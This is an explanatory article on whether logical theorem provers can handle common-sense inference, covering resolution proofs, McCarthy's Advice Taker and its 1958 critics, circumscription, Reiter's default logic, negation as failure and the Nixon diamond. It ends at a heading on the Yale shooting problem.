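# Automated reasoning for common sense: can theorem provers draw everyday inferences, and does general intelligence need them to?

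## Common sense, logic and theorem provers

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that draw inferences. Most work in the field deals with the strict deduction used in mathematics and logic. Its best-known product is the theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof that a given conclusion follows from given assumptions. Engineers use provers mainly to check that software and hardware behave correctly, and mathematicians use them on open problems. Since 1958 a smaller group of researchers, beginning with the American computer scientist John McCarthy, has hoped to write down what everybody knows about the world as logical formulas and have a prover infer from them, for instance, that a chair left in the rain will be wet. Researchers still disagree about whether this plan can work and whether a generally intelligent machine would need anything like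 it.

### What nearly everyone knows

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about time, space, objects, people and society without learning it at school, though the boundary is loose. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017), the computer scientist Ernest Davis takes it to be roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows, and admits that he means an urban, middle-class, English-speaking child from a rich country in this century. He leaves out school subjects, specialist facts and conventions, so he counts it as common sense that people play cards for fun, but not that a king outranks a jack.

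Davis's main example is a short passage about the Mona Lisa. On Sunday evening, 20 August 1911, the painting was hanging in the Louvre. When the museum reopened on Tuesday morning, it had vanished, and an empty frame turned up behind a radiator. Reporters converged on the building, where the acting director and his curators were speculating freely. The passage doesn't mention a theft, but readers infer one. They also infer that "vanished" is a figure of speech, because paintings do not literally disappear; that the theft took place between Sunday night and Tuesday morning; that the painting left the building; and that the curators do not know where it is and hope to get it back. These inferences draw on knowledge of physics, time, space, psychology and social institutions. Davis judged in 2017 that time was the only such domain close to solved, meaning that researchers knew how to write down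 the relevant knowledge.

People seldom put common-sense knowledge into words because they don't need to. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), a planning document for the American defence research agency DARPA, gives the example "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", which no listener takes to mean that the canyon was flying. This knowledge is hard to formalize because so much of it goes unstated. A chemist can copy the facts of chemistry from a textbook, but someone has to think of the fact that canyons don't move before they can write it down.

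### The link to general intelligence

The usual argument for counting common sense as part of general intelligence is that many unrelated tasks require it. Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected examples in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). When people read that someone stuck a pin in a carrot, pulled it out and found that "it" had a hole, they understand that the hole is in the carrot. A viewer of a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen infers an unseen table under the tablecloth and an unseen hot-water knob behind the dish rack. Someone planning a salad without lettuce does not consider cutting up a polyester shirt. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass that has a dead cockroach in it. In each case the text, picture or task does not supply the necessary fact, so the person or robot must already know it.

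Engineers can sometimes get round the requirement. Davis and Marcus describe how Google Translate, at the time, chose the right German word for "working" in short sentences about an electrician and a telephone, based on which words tend to occur near each other. When a few more words separated the noun from the verb, it described the electrician with the verb for functioning properly and the telephone with the verb for labouring. Davis and Marcus concluded that statistical substitutes like this would not reach human-level understanding. That conclusion now looks weaker. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. One component of their score is common sense, tested with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4, a language model (a program trained on large amounts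 of text to produce more of it) that OpenAI released in 2023, already earned full marks on that component.

The component is worth only 2 points in 100, but that is poor evidence that common sense matters little, since Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities equal shares to reward breadth, and questions elsewhere in the test also rely on everyday knowledge. One is whether a shopper carrying a closed can of crisps to the till is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, places common sense similarly. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and puts common-sense knowledge (causal, temporal, spatial, and about how objects behave) under memory and deduction under reasoning. Researchers who build logical systems make much the same division when they keep a knowledge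 base, a stored collection of facts and rules, separate from the prover that works on it.

The argument supports the claim that a general system needs everyday knowledge in some usable form. It gives no reason to think that the form must be logical, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism open. It also doesn't show that a large enough store of facts would be sufficient. Brachman and Levesque, who have spent much of their careers on logical representations, argue in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that fragments of common-sense knowledge, however many, do not add up to common sense. They would study common sense as part of a whole cognitive system with goals and a history.

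In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), founders of the logical approach, define an entity as intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, including its own goals, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, and can get more information when it needs it and act. They thought that a machine built to manipulate facts was the best prospect, but conceded that something might behave intelligently without being organised that way. One alternative they named was to let programs evolve by simulated natural selection. They found this less congenial, and possibly dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control".

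### From sentences to a proof

First-order logic is a formal language with names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". An axiom is a formula that the reasoner takes as given. For the wet chair, three axioms are enough:

- Anything that stands outdoors uncovered gets wet when it rains.
- This chair stood outdoors uncovered.
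- It rained.

If Exposed(x) means that x is standing outdoors uncovered, the general rule is ∀x (Exposed(x) ∧ Rained → Wet(x)), where ∀x means "for all x", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The three axioms entail that the chair is wet, meaning that this conclusion is true in every situation where the axioms are true. A program can't check these situations one by one, because there are infinitely many of them, differing in everything the axioms don't specify. A proof shows that the conclusion follows by manipulating symbols in a finite number of steps.

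Logic is more attractive than an ordinary database when information is incomplete. *Automatic Deduction For Commonsense Reasoning* (Moore, 1981) defends deduction on the ground that some kinds of incomplete information are hard to handle with other techniques. When the Mona Lisa was stolen in 1911, for example, the curators knew that somebody had taken it but not who. A table of thefts would have to leave the culprit's name blank. First-order logic can state "there exists an x such that x stole the Mona Lisa" as an axiom, and a prover can draw conclusions from it.

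Vampire, one of the strongest first-order provers, works by refutation (Šinkarovs and Rawson, *When Agda met Vampire*, 2026). It adds the negation of the desired conclusion to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. For example, if the axioms contradict "the chair is not wet", they imply that the chair is wet. Before searching, the prover rewrites every formula as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, so "if A and B, then C" becomes "not A, or not B, or C". The central rule of inference is resolution. When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the prover merges the two clauses and removes the matching pair.

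| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not Exposed(x), or not Rained, or Wet(x) | axiom |
| 2 | Exposed(chair) | axiom |
| 3 | Rained | axiom |
| 4 | not Wet(chair) | negated conclusion |
| 5 | not Exposed(chair), or not Rained | lines 1 and 4, with x = chair |
| 6 | not Rained | lines 5 and 2 |
| 7 | (empty) | lines 6 and 3 |

The prover assumes that the chair is not wet. By the rule, either it was not exposed or it did not rain (line 5). It was exposed, so it did not rain (line 6). But it did rain, which contradicts line 6. Striking out these two statements leaves a clause with no alternatives, which cannot be true, so the prover reports the conclusion as proved. The step to line 5 also needed unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. Here the prover substituted "chair" for x to make "Wet(x)" match "Wet(chair)".

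Nothing in these seven lines depends on what wetness is. If "Wet" were replaced with "P17" throughout, the proof would still work. The prover cannot use the fact that a wet chair is unpleasant to sit on, or that it will dry in the sun, until somebody writes that fact down as an axiom.

The table also omits the search for the proof. A program that tried every pairing would generate seven new clauses from the first four lines, but the proof needs only three. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a toy problem with three assumptions takes 21 lines by brute force and 8 with a better rule for choosing which clauses to combine; proofs in research can run to hundreds of thousands of steps. Much of the skill in building a prover lies in avoiding useless steps, which gets harder with every irrelevant axiom.

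### When no proof turns up

Without the axiom that it rained, the prover can still derive three new clauses, the shortest being "not Rained", and then it has nothing left to combine. It has reached no contradiction, so the conclusion does not follow. This is correct, because on a dry day the remaining axioms are true and the chair is dry.

The search does not always stop. Suppose the axioms also state that Anna is a person and that every person has a mother who is also a person. A prover that combines whatever it can will now derive that Anna's mother is a person, that her mother's mother is a person, and so on without end, though none of this is relevant to the chair. A strategy that never combines two axioms with each other would prevent this chain, but no strategy can prevent all such chains. Because first-order logic can describe any computer program, entailment in it is only semi-decidable.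 A suitable procedure will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the axioms, though nobody can compute in advance how long that will take. If the conclusion does not follow, the procedure may report this or run forever.

In practice every run has a time limit, so it can end with a proof, with an exhausted search that shows the conclusion does not follow, or with no answer. Exhausted searches can be rare. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025), Vampire had to settle about 22 million questions of whether one algebraic law implies another. In a first short pass, its ordinary search proved almost 7.9 million implications and showed that 778 others fail. Nearly all of the roughly 13.9 million negative answers came from a different method, which looks for a small finite structure in which the first law holds and the second does not.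 The comparison somewhat favours that method, because it ran first and the ordinary search received only the questions it had left unsettled. Still, the results clearly show that the ordinary search is good at proving implications and the finite-structure method at refuting them.

This matters more for common sense than for mathematics. A mathematician usually has some reason to believe a conjecture and can wait for a proof. The answer to an everyday question is very often that the conclusion doesn't follow, and a prover that has run for a minute without finding a proof hasn't shown that. The axioms may lack a needed fact, or a proof may exist but take another hour to find.

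The chair axioms are written in a restricted language, with no function symbols (expressions such as "the mother of x", which build new objects out of old ones) and only "for all", applied to whole sentences. Davis notes that any such set of axioms is decidable, meaning that a prover can always determine whether a conclusion follows from it. The axiom about mothers does not fit these restrictions, and neither would much of what a seven-year-old knows.

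### New facts cancel nothing

Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a conclusion. The proof above cites only lines 1 to 3 and the negated conclusion, so it remains correct whatever else anyone adds to the knowledge base.

Suppose a neighbour now mentions that the chair was standing against a sheltered wall and is dry. A person stops believing that the chair is wet but still believes that things left out in the rain generally get wet. The prover, given "the chair is not wet" as a fourth axiom, can still prove that the chair is wet. The axioms now contradict each other, and because a refutation prover works by finding contradictions, it can use this one to prove any statement, including false ones unrelated to the rain.

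Faster search does not help with this problem, which comes from treating the rule about rain as true without exception. Davis holds that strict deduction from certain facts "rarely suffices" in real situations, and he lists fourteen kinds of merely plausible inference that people rely on. For example, people who have never heard that they have a younger brother conclude that they don't have one, because they assume they would have heard by now. This conclusion is usually right, but a single letter could overturn it. To handle such inferences, McCarthy and others developed default rules, which hold unless something shows the present case to be an exception. These rules need a different kind of logic.

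### How much logic is supposed to explain

People who formalize everyday knowledge make different claims about the result, and Davis separates three positions. The strongest is that a substantial part of intelligent behaviour consists of a general-purpose prover working on a knowledge base of formulas. A weaker position is that the formal theory identifies the right concepts, even if the program proves nothing. The program might contain counterparts of "exposed", "rain" and "wet" and connect them by probabilities or analogy. The weakest is that the axioms characterize what the reasoner knows and how that knowledge bears on the task, without specifying its internal workings. Davis compares this to programs that solve differential equations numerically. Mathematicians can justify such a program by the theory of the real numbers, although none of that theory's axioms appear in its code.

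Many arguments about logic in AI go wrong by using evidence against one of these positions to dismiss another. If a language model answers that the chair will be wet, that is evidence against the claim that a machine needs a prover to get such answers, but not against the knowledge-level claim that a correct account of what the model has learned would include something like the rule about rain. The knowledge-level claim is therefore harder to refute, but it is less useful to an engineer because it doesn't specify how to build anything.

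McCarthy and Hayes had drawn different distinctions, between three kinds of adequacy in a representation. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of the garden as a vast collection of particles is metaphysically adequate, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to bring a towel. A representation is epistemologically adequate (Davis shortens the word to "epistemically") if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. McCarthy and Hayes give "John is at home" and "dogs chase cats" as examples of facts that a description in terms of particles cannot express in practice. Ordinary language can express both, but it cannot express what people know about recognizing a particular face. A representation is heuristically adequate if its language can also express the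 reasoning that goes into solving the problem. The chair axioms are not heuristically adequate, because their clauses cannot express sensible advice to a prover such as "ignore Anna's mother when the question is about rain".

McCarthy and Hayes proposed heuristic adequacy only tentatively and did little with it. They gave more weight to a related division of intelligence into an epistemological part, which is a representation of the world from which the solution follows, and a heuristic part, which is the mechanism that finds the solution. They thought most AI research up to 1969 had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their own paper entirely to the epistemological part. When a prover fails on an everyday question, the fault may lie in either part. To find out which, someone has to check whether the axioms entail the answer. If the only way to check is to run the same prover,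 a timeout doesn't show whether they do.

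## McCarthy's Advice Taker and rules that have exceptions

The plan to give a program everyday knowledge as logical formulas dates from a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes, hosted by the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, from 24 to 27 November 1958. There John McCarthy, then at MIT, described a program he had not yet written, which he called the Advice Taker.

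McCarthy (1960) began *Programs with Common Sense* by discussing how programs learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid positions from which it had lost. But no existing or proposed program could discover an abstract strategic idea such as the principle of the opposition in checkers. McCarthy thought a program was unlikely to discover an idea that it had no simple way to represent. He argued that to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told" it.

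Programmers instruct machines with sequences of commands, while people mostly instruct each other with declarative sentences that describe the situation, adding a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy granted that a procedure written as commands runs faster, but he preferred declarative sentences because they can build on what the hearer already knows. Their order also matters little, so the speaker can add an afterthought, and the speaker needs to know very little about the hearer's internal state.

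By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. The consequences need only be immediate, so the program does not have to find long proofs. The definition includes no measure of "sufficiently wide", so it serves more as a direction for research than as a test that a program could pass or fail.

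The Advice Taker was to run in a cycle. A deduction routine would take a short list of premises and derive everything that followed from them in one step. If one of the results was a command, the program would obey it and start again. McCarthy expected any intelligence the program had to lie in the procedures that chose the premises. The program should never run the deduction routine on everything it knew, because that would take too long.

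### Getting to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too. The premises fall into five groups:

- **Places.** at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county), with a rule that "at" is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- **Ways of moving.** The home is walkable and the county is drivable. If two places lie within a walkable area and I am at the first, I can walk to the second. If they lie within a drivable area, the car is at the first and I am at the car, I can drive to the second.
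- **The effect of going.** Once I have gone from x to y, I am at y.
- **The goal.** want(at(I, airport)).
- **Planning.** If condition x makes an action possible, and the action brings about z, then the action leads from x to z. Two such actions can form a chain. If x holds now, and a two-step plan leads from x to something I want, then do the first step.

From these premises McCarthy derives eight lines, which run as follows in English:

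1. If I am at the desk, I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
3. Once I have walked to the car, I am at the car.
4. Once I have driven to the airport, I am at the airport.
5. Walking leads from being at the desk to being at the car (lines 1 and 3).
6. Driving leads from being at the car to being at the airport (lines 2 and 4).
7. Walking and then driving leads from the desk to the airport (lines 5 and 6).
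8. Do: walk from the desk to the car.

Line 8 is a command, so the program acts as soon as it derives it.

McCarthy also sketched how the program would find these premises among everything in its memory. It would first look for facts filed under the goal of being at the airport. It would then look under the more general goal of being somewhere, where it would find the travel rules, and then under wanting anything at all, where it would find the planning rules. He left the details for another paper. *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, noted soon afterwards that Minsky and a colleague had begun to program a version, starting with routines for goals and subgoals. McCarthy was designing the programming language LISP partly for this purpose.

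### Bar-Hillel's objections

According to the proceedings, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and philosopher of language, opened the discussion of the paper by saying it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed.

He first objected to the rule that "at" is transitive. If "at" means "close to", a chain of neighbouring things would put everything close to everything else. McCarthy replied that his "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and that he had not tried to capture the English word. That answers the objection, which was minor anyway because none of the eight lines uses transitivity.

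Bar-Hillel also saw no point in McCarthy's remark that a machine with human competence would have nearly all the premises in memory. He considered it trivial if it meant only that a machine must know what a human knows to behave like one. McCarthy explained that he had wanted to rule out premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A machine would need n(n − 1)/2 such sentences for n places, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and people do not store them. The machine could instead derive them from a general rule and a list of locations. This was McCarthy's best answer, and it remains a good argument for using rules instead of stored answers.

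Bar-Hillel and McCarthy came closest to a real dispute over whether the conclusion followed. Bar-Hillel thought that "walk from your desk to your car" could not follow from the premises "in any serious sense", since a taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he intended the logic to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed". He was right about the logic, since line 8 does follow. But the taxi example shows that the last planning rule is a bad premise. It lets the program derive a command to take the first step of any two-step plan that leads to anything the traveller wants. If someone added rules about taxis, the program would derive a command to phone for one as well as the command to walk to the car. The premises include no way to compare the two plans, and because classical logic is monotonic, adding facts about prices would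 not remove either command.

Bar-Hillel was also right that the example ignored time. He had in mind the hour of the flight and the speed of the car, but the premises also fail to account for how actions change facts. Nothing in them cancels at(I, desk) once the traveller has walked away. The rule about going gives a new location only for the traveller, so after the drive the premises still place the car at home. McCarthy and Hayes later attached a situation to each fact to deal with change, and so ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

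Bar-Hillel called it the decisive question how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the few that mattered. He did not believe that any program could separate all the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem. McCarthy's printed reply does not address this, and his sketch of facts filed under goals is only a beginning. Researchers now call the task of choosing relevant facts axiom selection, and it still limits provers that work with large knowledge bases.

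Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, defended McCarthy on unexpected grounds. He said that he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and that the only test was whether the program worked. Bar-Hillel replied that this was no defence of a program meant to reason faultlessly. Selfridge agreed that he was defending McCarthy, not the program. Still, he had identified a flaw in the example, which had no way to reason sensibly from rules that are not strictly true.

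McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a far more complex model. He maintained that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the airport example, and that researchers could easily add complexity once they had solved them. The first of these claims proved correct, since a flat tyre is enough to break the rule that a person with a car can drive to the airport.

### The flat tyre and the missing oars

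Under McCarthy's rule, anyone who is at a car in a drivable area can drive it. This is false if the car has a flat tyre, but telling the program about the tyre does not stop it from concluding "I can drive to the airport", because that still follows from the old premises.

The obvious repair is to add a condition, so that the rule applies only if the tyres are sound. The program must then prove that the tyres are sound before it can conclude that it can drive. It will also need conditions for the fuel, the key, the battery and a lorry that may be blocking the drive, and someone can always think of another. Each condition makes the rule more accurate but harder to apply, because it gives the program one more thing to prove.

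By 1980 McCarthy was calling this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks of matching size, and adding further requirements would make the rule for using the boat "almost impossible to apply".

He developed the point with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries will be eaten. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to triples of numbers that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The search runs from 331 to 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings.

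McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. After McCarthy rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When McCarthy reveals the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The text neither mentions nor excludes any of these possibilities, so ordinary deduction from it cannot reject them. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a premise that nothing can go wrong with the boat and that there is no other way across, because people solve the puzzle without that premise.

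Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested using probabilities, because a bridge is merely unlikely. He replied that people settle on the normal reading before they think of a bridge or sea monster, let alone its probability. This fairly describes how a reasoner reaches its first interpretation, but it gives no reason to avoid probabilities afterwards. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, accepts that they would be fine "if we had the numbers".

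### Counting only the most normal situations

A logic whose conclusions can be cancelled by new information cannot use the usual definition of entailment, in which a conclusion follows if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. Davis points out that any logic defined this way is monotonic, because a new axiom can only rule out situations, so whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. McCarthy's method, circumscription, avoids this by considering only the situations with as few exceptions as the axioms allow.

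Minsky had challenged logicians to formalize what people know about which birds can fly, and McCarthy responded with a predicate for abnormality. A small version needs three axioms and one fact:

- (a) ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)): a bird that is not abnormal flies.
- (b) ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)): penguins are birds.
- (c) ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)): penguins do not fly.
- (d) Bird(Tweety).

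Suppose that Tweety is the only thing in the world. Logicians use the word "model" for a situation in which all the axioms are true, and here there are four:

| Model | Penguin(Tweety) | Flies(Tweety) | Ab(Tweety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |

In classical logic, the premises do not entail that Tweety flies, because Tweety does not fly in models 3 and 4. Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, those whose set of abnormal things cannot shrink. Model 1 has no abnormal things and the others have one each, so only model 1 remains, and Tweety flies in it.

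Adding the fact Penguin(Tweety) eliminates models 1, 2 and 3. No remaining model has fewer exceptions than model 4, so model 4 becomes the minimal model and the conclusion changes to "Tweety does not fly". No axiom has to be deleted, and the knowledge base stays consistent. In the earlier rain example, the classical prover could not revise its conclusion this way when a neighbour reported a dry chair.

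A formula can express the same idea. Write A(Ab, Flies, Penguin) for the four lines (a) to (d) joined by "and". Circumscription adds

¬∃p, f, q [A(p, f, q) ∧ p < Ab],

where p < Ab means that everything with property p is abnormal but some abnormal thing lacks p. In words, no other choice of the abnormal things, the flying things and the penguins would satisfy the axioms with a strictly smaller set of exceptions. The formula belongs to second-order logic, because "there exists" ranges over properties as well as objects.

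To use the formula in a proof, somebody has to guess suitable properties, here that nothing is abnormal, all birds fly and there are no penguins. This guess satisfies (a) to (d). If anything were abnormal, the guess would have fewer exceptions than the actual case, which the added formula rules out. So nothing is abnormal, and by (a) Tweety flies. After someone adds Penguin(Tweety), the guess that there are no penguins no longer satisfies the axioms, and the argument fails as it should. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) call this procedure "guess and verify" in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. An ordinary first-order prover can verify the guess, but a person usually has to supply it.

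The result depends on what may vary while the abnormal set is minimized. The example let both flying and being a penguin vary. If the models being compared had to agree on which things fly, none would have a smaller abnormal set than model 3, and circumscription could not conclude that Tweety flies. If they had to agree on which things are penguins, model 4 would block the conclusion in the same way. McCarthy also found a problem with letting too much vary. If the axioms name no particular bird, and "bird" and all the species may vary too, circumscription avoids exceptions by concluding that no birds exist. He proposed a separate "policy" database to record what to minimize and what to vary, but admitted that he found this idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

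Axioms may also need to specify that two names refer to different things. In lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), a bird named Chilly does not fly, and the goal is to conclude that another bird, Tweety, does. Their axioms include one stating that Chilly and Tweety are different. Without it, there would be a minimal model in which both names refer to the same flightless bird.

Suppose the rule about penguins also has exceptions. Let Ab₁ mark birds that are abnormal as birds, let Ab₂ mark penguins that are abnormal as penguins, and weaken (c) to "a penguin that is not Ab₂ does not fly". A penguin must now be an exception to one rule or the other. In one minimal model it is an abnormal bird and does not fly, while in another it is an abnormal penguin and flies. People choose the first because the rule about penguins is more specific. McCarthy obtained this result with an extra axiom,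 Penguin(x) → Ab₁(x), which stops the general rule from applying to penguins. Brewka and colleagues describe another solution, which gives the specific rule priority and minimizes its exceptions first. Either way, somebody has to tell the program which rule takes priority, and McCarthy's scheme needs two axioms for every new kind of flightless bird.

The same technique fixes the airport example. The driving rule gets one extra condition, that nothing prevents the trip. Separate axioms state that a flat tyre prevents it, an empty tank prevents it, and so on. If none of these hazards follows from the known facts, circumscription lets the program conclude that nothing prevents the trip. The program no longer has to prove each condition separately, and anyone can add a new hazard without rewriting the rule.

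Circumscription solves only part of the qualification problem. Someone still has to write the axiom that a flat tyre prevents driving, and a program without it will conclude that the car can be driven. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is only as good as the facts the reasoner has taken into account. In a river-crossing puzzle, circumscription acts as a rule of inference, because by convention nothing exists beyond what the text mentions. A person at a real river would treat its results as conjectures and might look for a bridge.

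### Reiter's default rules

The Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter took another route, starting from the idea that default conclusions are beliefs which later observations may overturn. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, keeps ordinary first-order formulas for what is certain and adds a new kind of inference rule for what is normally true. A default has the form

A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C.

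A is the prerequisite, B₁ to Bₙ are the justifications and C is the conclusion. If A is among the reasoner's beliefs, and each justification is consistent with those beliefs, the reasoner may add C. The rule that birds normally fly becomes

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x),

or "if x is a bird, and nothing in my beliefs implies that x does not fly, conclude that x flies".

The definition looks circular because the program must check consistency against its final beliefs, which depend on the defaults it applies. Reiter resolved this by guessing a complete set of beliefs, E, and then testing it. The test starts from the certain facts and adds everything that follows by classical logic and by those defaults whose justifications are consistent with E. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, a set of beliefs that it would be reasonable to hold.

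Suppose the only certain fact is Bird(Tweety), and E contains this fact and its logical consequences but not Flies(Tweety). Nothing in E rules out that Tweety flies, so the default applies and adds Flies(Tweety). The result differs from E, so E is not an extension. If E also contains Flies(Tweety), the same steps produce exactly E, so E is an extension. If the certain facts include that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the justification is inconsistent with any acceptable E. The default does not apply, and the only extension contains ¬Flies(Tweety).

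Default logic and circumscription often agree, but they sometimes differ. Suppose that canaries normally fly, sparrows normally fly, and Tweety is either a canary or a sparrow. Most people would infer that Tweety flies. Circumscription supports this inference, because there are models without exceptions and Tweety flies in all of them. Default logic does not, because a rule applies only if its prerequisite is among the beliefs, and neither "Tweety is a canary" nor "Tweety is a sparrow" is.

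Some sets of defaults have no extension. An example is a set containing only the rule "if it is consistent that the door is shut, conclude that the door is open". If a reasoner's beliefs leave the door's position unsettled, the rule applies and adds the belief that the door is open. But once that belief is included, the rule no longer applies, and nothing supports the belief. Because an extension covers all of a reasoner's beliefs, adding this rule to a larger set can also leave the reasoner with no acceptable beliefs about birds. Brewka and colleagues report that an extension always exists when every default is normal, meaning that its only justification is identical to its conclusion, as in the rule about birds. They also report that normal defaults suffice for many applications, though rules that interact in more complicated ways need the general form.

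### Negation as failure

Programmers already had a simpler device. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, includes an operator "not" that succeeds when the attempt to prove something fails. In Prolog-like notation, the knowledge about birds might read:

- flies(X) if bird(X) and not abnormal(X)
- abnormal(X) if penguin(X)
- bird(tweety)

To decide whether Tweety flies, the program first proves bird(tweety). It then tries to prove abnormal(tweety), which requires penguin(tweety). This attempt fails because the program finds no such fact and no rule that would yield one. The failure makes "not abnormal(tweety)" succeed, so the program answers yes. If someone adds penguin(tweety), the answer changes to no.

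Databases apply the same principle on a large scale. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that the database does not imply is treated as false. Brewka and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for a 5 p.m. flight from Chicago to Dallas. If the table lists no such flight, the system answers that there isn't one. This is reasonable because an airline's timetable is meant to be complete, but the assumption needs more care when applied to a person's knowledge of the world, which is incomplete.

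The closed-world assumption also fails when information takes the form of alternatives. Suppose a program is told only that the car key is in the drawer or in the coat. It cannot prove that the key is in the drawer, so under the closed-world assumption the key is not there. The same reasoning rules out the coat, and the two results together contradict what the program was told. Circumscription does better, since its minimal models put the key in exactly one of the two places. Prolog avoids the contradiction because the facts and rules of its basic language cannot express "in the drawer or in the coat". This is a serious restriction, because being able to state such incomplete information was one of the main reasons for using logic instead of a database.

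### When defaults conflict

The standard example of conflicting rules is the American president Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. Researchers call the case the Nixon diamond, after the shape of the diagram that links Nixon to both groups and both groups to pacifism.

In default logic, the two rules produce two extensions. If the reasoner applies the rule about Quakers first, it believes that Nixon is a pacifist, and this belief blocks the other rule. If it applies the rule about Republicans first, it believes that he is not a pacifist. Circumscription likewise yields two minimal models, one in which Nixon is an abnormal Republican and one in which he is an abnormal Quaker. Giving priority to the more specific rule settled the penguin case, but it cannot help here because neither group contains the other.

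A program can handle conflicting extensions in two ways. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, so it may accept either answer. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with keeping incompatible conjectures, since a reasoner can later decide between them or use one to look for exceptions to the other. This is more useful to someone who has time to investigate than to a traveller who has to choose now between the car and a taxi.

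The number of extensions doubles with each independent conflict, so ten people in Nixon's position, each independent of the others, yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Everyday rules conflict constantly, and neither formalism provides a way to decide which of two rules deserves more trust unless somebody supplies that information. Reiter's defaults carry no weights, and McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription does not weigh evidence and fits only cases that allow "snap decisions".

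### Showing that something cannot be proved

The second drawback is computational. Before a program applies the rule about birds, it must establish that its beliefs do not imply ¬Flies(Tweety). First-order provers cannot, in general, show that no such proof exists.

A classical prover can eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but default logic loses that guarantee. Brewka and colleagues note that first-order default reasoning is not even semi-decidable, so a conclusion may follow from the defaults although no algorithm can establish that it does. Circumscription is at least as bad, because it turns a first-order theory into a second-order formula, and no complete prover for second-order logic can exist. One of McCarthy's examples suggests why circumscription is so hard to automate. When he circumscribed the statement that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of every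 natural number is one too, he got the principle of mathematical induction. A method that can produce induction from two short axioms is far more powerful than anything a first-order prover can handle automatically.

Finite cases are easier, though still hard. If the knowledge base uses only propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, a program can always find the answer eventually. But choosing which defaults to apply adds another difficulty. Brewka and colleagues note that even if a machine could answer every classical propositional question in a single step, default reasoning would still be as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. However, default rules can express some knowledge in exponentially less space than classical formulas.

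A program that reasons with defaults also has more trouble ignoring irrelevant information. A classical proof depends only on the axioms it cites, but an extension depends on every default in the knowledge base. In the worst case, a program must examine all of them, including the one about the door, before it can conclude anything about Tweety. Reiter reduced this problem for a large class of common defaults by giving a complete proof method and showing how to connect it to a resolution prover. The program can look for a proof that uses a few defaults, then check that their conclusions are consistent with the known facts, though this check still involves searching for a contradiction that may not exist.

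For a small knowledge base in a restricted language, such as the one about the wet chair, the check always finishes. In full first-order logic, a practical system has to stop the check at some point. GK, a recent prover for everyday questions, puts a time limit on its search for exceptions and applies the default if it finds none. A faster computer might therefore find an exception in time and reach the opposite conclusion from the same axioms.

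## The Yale shooting problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

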